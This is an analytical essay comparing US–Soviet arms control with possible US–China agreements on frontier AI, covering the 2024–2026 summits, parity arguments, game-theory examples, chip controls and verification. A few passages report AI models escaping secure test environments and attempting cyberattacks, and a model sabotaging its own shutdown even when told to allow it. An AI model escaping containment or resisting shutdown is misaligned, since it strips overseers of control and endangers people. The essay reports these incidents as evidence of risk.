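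Downs and colleagues also warn that a deep agreement needs a credible response to cheating. Their example is the Washington Naval Treaty, which they describe as both the most ambitious arms control agreement and the one with the most violations. The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* each weighed almost 36,000 tons, against a limit of 33,000. The Japanese broke the rules more seriously and often in secret. Downs and colleagues cite research that found the United States missed most of the Japanese violations, and that domestic politics discouraged a firm response to those it knew about or suspected. R Street used this treaty to argue against binding limits on AI, but the record also suggests that the United States did too little to detect and respond to cheating.

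A ban on superintelligence, or a long pause in frontier AI, would be a deep agreement, because companies in both countries are spending heavily to build more capable models. The SALT I launcher freeze is a weak precedent for that. The INF Treaty is a better one, although both governments had other weapons that could replace the missiles it eliminated.

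## What the United States and China had agreed on AI by December 2026

On 22 September 2025, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, more than 200 scientists, former politicians and other public figures called on governments to agree on international red lines for AI by the end of 2026. Supporters of their statement, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, included ten Nobel laureates and some employees of leading AI companies. The call gave examples of what governments could prohibit, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons or copy itself without human approval, but left the choice to them. By 5 December 2026, the United States and China had signed no agreement to prohibit anything.

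The call proposed a "political agreement", which, unlike a treaty, would not be binding, though it also asked for robust enforcement. Two days later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss the risks of AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after Biden and Xi had agreed to hold such talks. They issued separate summaries and no joint text. The Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

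In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. It is the closest the two countries have come to an AI red line, but neither leader signed anything, and the statement included no way to check compliance. Checking would require examining each country's nuclear command system, which is among its most closely guarded secrets. The statement also required little change from the United States, which had already adopted the same policy in its 2022 nuclear review.

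### Beijing and Washington, 2026

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to build a constructive relationship of "strategic stability", but this set no limits on AI. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) compares the two governments' accounts and finds that they meant different things by the phrase. The White House emphasised practical deals, while China presented the phrase as a doctrine. In US–Soviet arms control, stability meant removing the reward for striking first, but here it covers the whole relationship. In September the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, said it included respect for each side's "core interests and major concerns", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026).

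Plans for a new AI dialogue became public in July, and officials held the first session in September, during trade talks in the United States (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026)). Diplomats and security officials had led the Geneva talks, but officials now discussed AI alongside tariffs. Trade officials meet often and have their leaders' attention, but the arrangement could also make progress on AI depend on a trade dispute, much as Gorbachev delayed the INF treaty by linking it to missile defence.

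Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, after which each government published its own list of results. IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House text, and Xinhua published the Chinese text as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two are similar enough that officials probably agreed most of the wording in advance.

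| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for "AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No such agreement listed |

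The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, whereas Sanders uses "superintelligence" to mean AI more capable than any human, which he wants to ban. A treaty has to define what it limits, so negotiators would have to agree on a definition before they could write a limit.

The two governments promised to exchange views and set up a channel. Either could stop without breaking international law, and neither promised to restrain its AI development. The only things to check were whether the meetings took place and whether each side reported its incidents, and neither could easily know about an incident the other had kept quiet.

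The channel was still poorly defined. Prescott (2026) wrote in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* that it might amount to Bessent and a Chinese vice premier agreeing to pick up their phones in a crisis. Prescott also cited a *WIRED* report that a more formal version lacked both Trump's approval and China's explicit consent. As of mid-November, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). In early December, it was still unclear whether the channel was working.

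### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of the agreement from the interview:

- humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes
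- AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions"
- nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved

The first rule would bar a drone from choosing a target without a human, while the third would let an officer order an attack and leave every later decision to software.

The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention an agreement on military AI. It reports that Xi said the two countries should strengthen coordination on AI safety and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It reports no remarks on AI from Trump. On 28 November, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

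The reported Shenzhen agreement is hard to rely on because the US side described it in three ways and the Chinese government did not mention it. That makes it weaker than the Lima agreement, for which both governments published the same commitment. Bessent may still have described a real conversation accurately. The Chinese government might have left it out because nobody had settled the wording, or because Xi had agreed only to a general principle.

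BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had also agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" and had discussed superintelligence without defining it. Xinhua's account does not mention the guardrails.

| Meeting | What the governments announced on AI | Written form | Binding? | Could anyone check compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
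| Geneva, May 2024 | Talks on risks | Separate summaries | No | No limit to check |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Matching statements in separate accounts | No | No |
| Beijing, May 2026 | No limit; general language on "strategic stability" | Separate accounts | No | No limit to check |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | Separate lists with similar wording | No | Only whether officials met and sent warnings |
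| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions, according to Bessent | Spoken, in Bessent's interview; absent from the Chinese account | No | No |

### What each government says it wants

Trump has rejected international limits on AI. On 22 September 2026, two days before hosting Xi at the White House, he told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. After the summit he said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was also China's position. He repeated his position in Shenzhen, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

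Bessent has been more open to cooperation, within limits. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that they would need to manage new kinds of risk as the technology advanced (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the plan included no commitment to slow AI development. Two months earlier, he had warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez's *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (2026)).

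Bessent told CNBC that the rule on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition", which is probably why it was easy to accept. In Downs and colleagues' terms, the rule would be a shallow agreement if both armed forces already planned to keep a human involved in major operations. It would be deeper if it stopped either from using autonomous weapons it wanted, but then it would affect the competition.

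China's official statements are more favourable to international rules. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, also contains Xi's phrase about human control. In it, China called for caution in military uses of AI and opposed technological monopolies and barriers to the supply of AI technology, an evident reference to American export controls on advanced chips. In July 2025 China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, possibly with its headquarters in Shanghai.

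These documents do not propose a cap or a pause for frontier AI. China has gone slightly further on weapons. In 2018 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Its definition covered only weapons that, among other conditions, nobody could switch off once launched, so few real systems would qualify.

Trump was therefore partly right about China's position. Neither government has publicly proposed a limit on how capable AI models may become. But Xi has repeatedly asked for joint work on safety, which goes beyond leaving AI where it is. China also has an interest in sounding cooperative, since calling for human control commits it to little and makes the United States look like the obstacle.

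The two governments also disagree about chips. The US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and extended the limits to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. If China asked for chips in return for accepting limits on AI, the United States could agree only by loosening controls it relies on to stay ahead.

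Each side also suspects that the other wants talks because the other is losing. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had sought the AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining an advantage. Similar suspicion did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from reaching agreement in 1972, but by then their negotiators had been drafting limits for two and a half years.

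### How long the Cold War talks took

| Negotiation | Start | Signature | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | August 1963 | 4 years 9 months |
| ABM Treaty and SALT I Interim Agreement | November 1969 | May 1972 | 2 years 6 months |
| INF Treaty | November 1981 | December 1987 | 6 years, including a break of more than 15 months |
| AI, counting from Geneva | May 2024 | None by 5 December 2026 | Nearly 2 years 7 months so far |
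| AI, counting from the new dialogue | September 2026 | None by 5 December 2026 | Less than 3 months so far |

Counting from Geneva, the United States and China have been in contact over AI for slightly longer than the SALT negotiations took. But the SALT delegations held seven sessions in Helsinki and Vienna, while the AI officials met once in 2024 and then apparently not again for more than two years. Counting from September 2026 is fairer to the negotiators, but it leaves out the time both governments lost.

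The red lines deadline was short by Cold War standards. Governments had 15 months, half as long as SALT took, to reach an agreement that would include many more countries. The negotiators in Moscow finished the test ban in ten days only because their governments had been discussing the subject for almost five years. Missing the deadline would therefore be weak evidence that an agreement is impossible. But governments may have less time to act on AI than they had with missiles. Even in SALT, the chance to ban MIRVs had largely passed before the delegations made their proposals.

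The US–Soviet hotline is weak evidence that the incident channel is a first step toward a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the hotline before signing any of the four treaties, but they did so less than seven weeks before signing the test ban, when the talks on testing were already in their fifth year. The hotline agreement was also much more specific than anything announced on AI. Its annex set out the cable route and the equipment, and the line opened ten weeks after the agreement was signed.

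A closer precedent is the September 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, which the United States and the Soviet Union worked out during SALT. It bound each country to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war. The US–China channel has a similar purpose, but the two governments have not published a binding obligation to report AI incidents or a definition of what counts as one.

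### Failing, or only begun

Jamieson Greer, the American trade representative, said the September summit had produced "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). Prescott, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, thinks the summit may come to look like a "fatal blunder". Around the same time, OpenAI said it had paused training of its most capable models after one escaped its secure testing environment, yet Trump hosted technology executives at a state dinner for Xi instead of using the visit to negotiate safeguards.

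Other observers put more weight on the meetings. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating, even without a breakthrough. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. The two militaries also agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Trump and Xi planned a fourth meeting in Miami in mid-December, and Bessent said American and Chinese leaders had never met so often in one year (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026).

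The second reading is more convincing about the dialogue. It was less than three months old, so it is too early to call it a failure, and it might still produce a narrow result. In *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) considered a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks.

There is little sign that the AI talks are heading towards limits, although "only begun" suggests that they are. When Johnson announced the SALT talks in 1968, their stated purpose was to limit missiles and missile defences. The purpose of the AI dialogue is to exchange views, and Trump has said he does not want limits. Within five months of SALT opening, the American delegation had proposed a ban on MIRVs and a limit on missile defences. For the AI dialogue to keep pace, either government would have to propose a specific limit by about February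 2027.

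## Parity, a decisive lead and shared fear of catastrophe

Chris McGuire led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, and before that worked on arms control with Russia. In *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published during Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, McGuire called an agreement governing AI development "exceedingly unlikely". McGuire argues that two countries have limited strategic weapons only when they had reached strategic parity, a rough overall balance in which neither side has a usable advantage, or when one of them had decided that it could not win and should accept a bad deal.

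McGuire also makes the narrower claim that no treaty on a critical technology has made the leading country give up its overall advantage, or held back a trailing country that still thought it could catch up. The United States is ahead in AI and China still hopes to overtake it, so McGuire thinks neither country is ready to sign.

### The four treaties

| Treaty | Balance at signing | Does it fit McGuire's rule? |
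|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | United States well ahead | No, though it fits the narrower claim |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Rough parity; United States ahead in missile defence technology, Soviet Union in deployment | Yes |
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | Soviet Union ahead in launchers, United States in warheads | Yes, if the two leads cancel out |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Rough parity in long-range weapons; Soviet Union far ahead in the banned missiles | Yes, on either ground |

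The test ban is the hardest case for McGuire, who lists it among the treaties negotiated at parity. McGuire cites the identical limits and the large number of tests both countries had already carried out, but identical limits do not show equal strength. The Joint Chiefs still spoke of American superiority in 1963, and Khrushchev later admitted that his country had been in a relatively weak position. But he had not given up the race, since the large Soviet missile build-up came after the treaty.

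The narrower claim still holds because the test ban let the main competition continue. The United States kept its lead, and the Soviet Union could keep developing warheads through underground tests. The two countries could fear each other without having equal arsenals, because even the weaker Soviet force could have killed millions of Americans in retaliation.

The 1972 agreements fit the parity explanation better. Kosygin rejected limits in 1967, when the Soviet Union was behind in missiles, and Brezhnev accepted them once it had caught up. But calling the two sides equal means weighing a Soviet lead in launchers against an American lead in warheads, and there is no agreed way to do that. An analyst who already knows that a treaty followed can easily decide that the two leads cancelled out. Parity was also not enough by itself, since the balance was already close when the MIRV ban failed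 in 1970 and still close when the Soviet delegation walked out of the INF talks in 1983.

Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union gave up 825 launchers and the United States gave up 283. McGuire attributes the treaty to Gorbachev's belief that his country could not afford to continue the arms race. That explanation is plausible, but the two countries were also at parity in long-range weapons, so the case cannot show which of McGuire's two conditions mattered.

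The failed attempts at agreement support McGuire's rule more than the treaties do. Stalin rejected the Baruch Plan in 1946, when the Soviet Union was behind and he expected it to catch up. Nixon would not give up the US lead in MIRVs in 1970. McGuire's rule is too broad for all arms control, but it is a reasonable guide to limits on the technology that the rivals care about most.

### How far ahead the United States is

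Estimates of the American lead in AI depend on what people measure. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one capability index. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, in April 2026. Caixin Global (2026) reported the results of Stanford University's annual AI Index. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) forecast how much compute (chips and processing capacity) each country's companies would have. In the Council on Foreign Relations' debate *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby gave a lower figure than his opponent, McGuire.

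| Source | What it compares | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best American and Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | About 8 months |
| McGuire, September 2026 | American and Chinese AI companies | 6 to 12 months |
| Mallaby, 2026 | American and Chinese models | 3 to 6 months |
| Stanford, in Caixin Global | Performance of the top models | 2.7 per cent |
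| Rhodium Group | Compute in 2027 (forecast) | 7 to 12 times as much, depending on American policy |

The Stanford figure looks like parity, while the compute forecast looks like American dominance. Most measures of the lead in months fall between the two. Comparisons of released models may understate the lead, because American companies have stronger unreleased models. China is ahead in robots and scientific publications, according to Caixin Global's summary, and Mallaby thinks that how quickly a country puts AI to use may matter more than a few months' lead in the models. A negotiator could try to balance these strengths as SALT I balanced launchers and warheads, but both governments would have to consider the result fair.

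China has reasons to think it can catch up. DW, the German broadcaster, reported in 2026 that China had cut its lag from as much as five years to a few months. In an earlier essay, *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire noted that Chinese companies and officials call American chip controls their biggest constraint. They may therefore expect to close the gap once they have enough chips. Chinese leaders' private assessments are not public, so McGuire infers their beliefs from statements like these.

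Some Chinese strategists also draw the opposite lesson from Sanders about the INF Treaty. McGuire reports that leading Chinese military writers think arms control concessions weakened the Soviet Union and contributed to its decline. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an American columnist described mentioning US–Soviet nuclear cooperation to a counterpart in Beijing, who replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Citing Gorbachev as an example may therefore make Chinese officials more suspicious of a treaty.

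### Whether a lead in AI could be decisive

A decisive lead is an advantage so large and lasting that the rival cannot recover from it. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, a few thousand more warheads could not give either side such a lead. A lead in AI might become decisive because AI can help build better AI. Rhodium Group describes a dispute over what would happen if models could build their successors without human help. Anthropic and many advocates of tight chip controls think the first country to reach that point might gain a lasting lead. Jensen Huang, who ran the chip company NVIDIA until November 2026, expects it to be a more ordinary step in AI's development.

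McGuire says AI models are doubling in capability every four months. At that rate, an eight-month lead would make the leader's models four times as capable as its rival's, and a 24-month lead would make them 64 times as capable. If AI also speeds up the leader's research, the lead in months grows too. But nobody knows how much military power a fourfold difference in capability would bring.

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could end mutual vulnerability. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most human intellectual work, would not let a country safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival. The attacker could not rehearse the operation realistically, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons around and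 keep critical systems off networks. This is a good reason to doubt that AI would let one power conquer the other, but it does not rule out a lasting economic lead or an advantage in cyberattacks that stop short of war.

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* is also sceptical. Its author, who spent 35 years building American technology businesses in China, has seen assumptions about technological dominance quickly prove wrong. The American nuclear monopoly ended after four years, but that precedent may not apply to AI, because an atomic bomb did not help its owner design the next one, as an AI system might.

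Governments may act on the fear of a decisive lead even if Fearon is right. Karl Mueller makes this point in the same collection, arguing that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines a prediction that great powers would use cyberattacks or even missiles against a rival's data centres to stop it from reaching superintelligence first. Fear of a decisive lead could make a treaty more valuable to both sides, but it would also make each more afraid of stopping while the other continued.

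### When a leader would sign

Some invented numbers show how a lead affects the decision to sign. Suppose that winning the AI race is worth 100 to a country and losing is worth nothing. A catastrophe, such as humans losing control of an AI system, costs each country 200, whoever wins. If both accept limits, each gets 50. Let w be a country's chance of winning, and q the chance that racing leads to catastrophe. The country prefers mutual limits when

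50 > 100w − 200q.

A leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning expects a payoff of 80 − 200q from racing, where q is its estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Signing is worth 50, so the leader signs only if it puts q above 15 per cent. If the two sides are equally likely to win, racing is worth 50 − 200q to each, and any risk of catastrophe is enough to make signing the better choice.

A country that gave itself only a 20 per cent chance of winning would sign even if racing were safe. If Chinese leaders instead thought their chance was 60 per cent, they would sign only if they put the risk above 5 per cent. The Americans, who still think their own chance is 80 per cent, would sign only if they put the risk above 15 per cent. The two sides' estimates of their chances of winning add up to more than 100 per cent, so at least one side is too optimistic, and that optimism makes an agreement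 harder.

The thresholds also depend on the treaty's terms. Freezing AI at its present level would preserve the American lead, so suppose that limits are worth 70 to the United States and 30 to China. The American threshold then falls to 5 per cent while the Chinese one rises to 15 per cent, so terms that make a treaty easier for Washington to accept can make it harder for Beijing.

The example leaves out a great deal:

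- Either country might cheat.
- The risk of catastrophe probably depends on how fast the countries race.
- A catastrophe might destroy the winner's prize as well, which would lower the leader's threshold from 15 per cent to about 11.
- The loser might still benefit from AI that the winner develops.
- Other countries might overtake both of them while they hold back.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a more careful model, built for RAND, an American research institute. Two identical countries each choose between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects safety. Exactly one develops AGI, but the other still gains something from using it. When the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risk, both tend to speed up. When the risk outweighs the advantage, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more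 stable. The model assumes both countries see the same risks and benefits, so it leaves out the disagreement between Washington and Beijing over who is likely to win.

### Hiroshima and Cuba compared with AI incidents

The leaders who signed the test ban had strong evidence that nuclear war would be a catastrophe. They had seen what one bomb did to Hiroshima, scientists had measured the fallout from tests, and Kennedy and Khrushchev had lived through the Cuban crisis. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites a report that Kennedy put the chance of the crisis ending in nuclear war at one in three or more. At that level of risk, the leading side in the example would choose limits even if it were certain to win. Kennedy was judging one crisis rather than a long arms race, but his estimate shows how seriously he took the danger.

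Finke argues that this fear also persuaded governments to accept inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they might otherwise have thought too expensive or intrusive. But fear alone was not enough, since the Baruch Plan failed within 18 months of Hiroshima.

McGuire thinks China is less willing to accept limits partly because its leaders never went through anything like the Cuban missile crisis, and says US–Soviet nuclear talks produced nothing substantive before that crisis. This overstates the crisis's effect, because the test moratorium and the near-agreement of 1960 came first. China also had a nuclear scare in 1969, when its leaders left Beijing for fear of a Soviet attack after Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border.

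The evidence of danger from AI was growing by late 2026. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) reports that powerful unreleased models had escaped from secure test environments, reached the open internet and attempted cyberattacks. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI then called for slower development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) recounts that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had already asked the US government to support an international effort to make it possible to control the pace of development. In an October poll quoted in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly.

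These incidents are evidence that companies can lose control of their models, but none has caused anything like the destruction of Hiroshima. A sceptical leader can treat them as security failures that companies will fix. To be as worried as Kennedy was, a president would have to accept a forecast that much worse incidents will follow.

The two dangers also have different sources. During the Cold War, each side feared the other's weapons, so limits on those weapons made it safer. An American AI system that escaped human control would endanger Americans whether or not China had one, and the United States could reduce that risk by slowing its own companies. Lifland and colleagues argue that this would also slow China, because Chinese companies learn from American models and steal American methods. If so, the United States would lose less of its lead by slowing down than Johnson feared when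 he rejected a moratorium.

### Whether restraint is rational

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, gives one reason a close race strengthens the case for a truce. If both countries develop transformative AI at about the same time, neither gains a sudden advantage. In the example, too, a country with even odds needs less fear of catastrophe to prefer limits than a country that expects to win.

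A country that prefers a treaty to a race might still cheat on it. If China stopped and the United States secretly kept racing, the United States would be sure to win, and racing would be worth 100 − 200q. That is more than the treaty's value of 50 whenever the risk of catastrophe is below 25 per cent. Between 15 and 25 per cent, the United States would prefer a treaty to a race, but would do better still by cheating undetected. Above 25 per cent, it would want to keep the treaty as long as China did too. Martin and Kelly's conclusion therefore needs either a very high estimate of the danger or a good chance of catching cheats. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, arguing that restraint makes sense only when each side is confident that the other is also constrained.

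Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that restraint would be irrational for the United States. They say the United States and China want incompatible world orders and are racing for the power to shape them, so a treaty on AI would not remove the cause of the race. In their view, China is behind in advanced models and chips and would gain from any rule that slowed others. They also consider AI a general-purpose technology, like an industrial base, that governments cannot count and cap as they did missiles. They propose that the United States develop AI as quickly as possible while denying China chips, chipmaking tools and expertise.

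Their argument gives too little weight to the danger of catastrophe. They describe an experiment in which an OpenAI model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in seven of 100 when researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. They conclude that AI systems may act to protect themselves, yet still recommend going as fast as possible. In the example, that advice makes sense for a leader only if the risk of catastrophe is small, and their own evidence gives some reason to doubt that it is.

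Dodge and Hochberg also disagree with McGuire about what China wants. They say China strongly prefers AI arms control, while McGuire says it is very unlikely to accept meaningful limits. Both claims could be partly right, because the rules China has called for do not include a cap on its own models.

### Chip controls as pressure

McGuire wants the United States to use chip controls to convince China that it cannot catch up. In the essay written before the Beijing summit in May, McGuire considered three ways to make China willing to negotiate seriously: letting it catch up, waiting for an AI disaster as frightening as the Cuban crisis, or applying "maximum pressure". McGuire favoured the third and estimated that closing the loopholes in chip controls could extend the American lead from eight months to between 18 and 24 months. Chinese firms would produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing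 power in 2026 as American ones, so they depended heavily on American technology.

A larger lead might persuade China to sign, but under McGuire's own rule it would give the United States less reason to. In the example, raising the American chance of winning from 80 to 95 per cent raises the risk at which Washington would sign from 15 to 22.5 per cent. McGuire expects China to accept even modest limits on American AI if it falls far enough behind, but does not explain why the United States would still want to offer them.

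The closest Cold War precedent for this kind of pressure is the American missile deployment before the INF Treaty. The Soviet delegation at first walked out of the talks in response. Chinese leaders could also respond to tighter controls by spending more on their own chips.

Rhodium Group forecasts that strict enforcement would double the American advantage in compute in 2027, from six times China's to 12 times. By 2030 the advantage could be 17 times if Chinese chip production grew slowly, but only five times if it grew quickly. If the United States instead let Chinese companies rent more American computing power, the advantage would fall to between three and five times. Strict controls would probably preserve a larger lead, but they could not guarantee one large enough to make China give up.

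Mallaby thinks the controls have already failed. In an interview that The Wire China published in May 2026, he called for an AI safety agreement like the US–Soviet ones. During their debate, McGuire acknowledged that Chinese companies could legally train models on American cloud services, a loophole that the Commerce Department moved to close in November. McGuire still argued that Chinese AI would be better without the controls. That is probably true, but it doesn't contradict Mallaby's point that the controls have not produced a lead long enough to change China's policy.

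China can also apply pressure. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* points out that China controls about 70 per cent of the world's supply of rare earths and restricted exports of them in 2025. When the United States raised tariffs, manufacturers rerouted their supply chains. Advanced chips are harder to replace than most goods, but the United States would have to expect retaliation if it tightened controls.

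Salib and Goldstein would use the controls differently. They think China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should threaten to throttle China's AI development unless it accepts a deal that slows both countries. This is more promising than asking China to accept second place, because it offers China something in return for restraint. But Washington would have to give up some of the pressure that protects its lead, something a leader is likely to resist if McGuire's rule holds. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, opposes making safety part of such a bargain. A social media account linked to Chinese state television had already warned that safety talks might be another attempt to contain China, and explicit threats over chips would make that warning more convincing.

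China Books Review's *Before parity* argues that the United States should shape international norms while it still leads, because it assumes China will eventually catch up. McGuire would have Washington widen the lead first and negotiate later. The MIRV talks support the first approach, since the American lead did not last and Washington then had to bargain without it. Rhodium Group expects Washington to do neither consistently, because rivalries in the White House and fear of Chinese retaliation will keep it from committing to either strict controls or a deal. China would then have time to build its own chip industry, with little new reason to accept limits.

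## Checking missiles and checking AI training

Even if the United States and China both preferred an agreement to a race, either could gain by secretly breaking it, so each would want to check the other and would have to accept checks in return. The Cold War agreements mostly limited things that each side could count from outside, such as missile silos. Under an AI agreement, each side would need to count the other's computer chips and probably find out what they were being used for.

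### Enough transparency and enough secrecy

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because of the transparency–security trade-off, which often leads states to refuse inspections. They find the common explanation, that states fear secret cheating, incomplete because a state can remove that fear by letting inspectors in.

Iraq is their clearest example. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces. The palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so the inspectors had good reason to search them. Saddam also lived in them, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams.

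In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm and another watches it. In each period the first state can secretly invest in a new weapon. The attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it fails, the watching state detects it with probability *τ*. A deal saves the two sides *S*, the cost of an arms race or war, and the watching state can offer up to that much as a reward for compliance. *G* is how much better off a newly armed state is than one that has lost the deal. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, a deal can deter cheating when

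[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k.

The left side is the most a cheat can expect to lose, because the deal ends if the attempt succeeds or is detected. The right side is the expected gain from trying. Suppose an attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success and costs 1, the deal saves 10, and the new weapon is worth 40. The watching state then needs at least a 62.5 per cent chance of detecting a failed attempt. If the weapon is worth 30, 37.5 per cent is enough.

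If satellites and spies can reach that level on their own, the two states can sign without inspectors. Otherwise the inspected state has to open up, and what inspectors learn may make it easier to attack. So there is also a highest safe level of openness, beyond which the watching state would rather exploit its new knowledge than keep the deal. An agreement with inspections is possible only when

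lowest level that deters cheating ≤ highest level that is safe.

If Iraq had needed to accept inspections with at least a 62.5 per cent chance of detection, but Washington could have learned how to remove Saddam from any inspections with more than a 50 per cent chance, no inspection plan could have met both limits.

In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether each side was complying, however decisive the forbidden weapon was. The watching state would learn of cheating at once and could respond as well as it could have without a deal. This implies that countries could agree to limit even an AI technology that might give one of them a decisive lead, provided monitoring was very good. However, the model assumes that the two sides can divide the savings in a way that suits both, and McGuire doubts that a leader and a follower in AI could do that.

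Officials on both sides thought in these terms from early in the Cold War. A 1951 CIA report on disarmament warned that more thorough inspection would increase "the risk of sensitive disclosures by the US". The Soviets made a similar point in a 1959 proposal at the United Nations. Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers later reached agreements when satellites made inspectors unnecessary, as in SALT I, or when negotiators replaced the most intrusive inspections with ones that revealed less, as in the INF Treaty.

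The INF case is the weaker test of the two. In those years, Soviet political leaders also concluded that their generals had resisted inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. New leaders were reassessing an old risk, so the case does not show how much of the agreement was due to a milder trade-off and how much to Gorbachev's wish for a treaty.

### Telling military uses from civilian ones

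The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) rates, on two scales, 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one, and inspectors need to look more closely when it is low. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. The more integrated a technology is, the more a close inspection will reveal that has nothing to do with the agreement.

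| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles after 1970: limits, with several ways to check them | Warships and aircraft: limits, with national monitoring or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Production of nuclear fuel: limits, with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, anti-satellite weapons: almost no limits |

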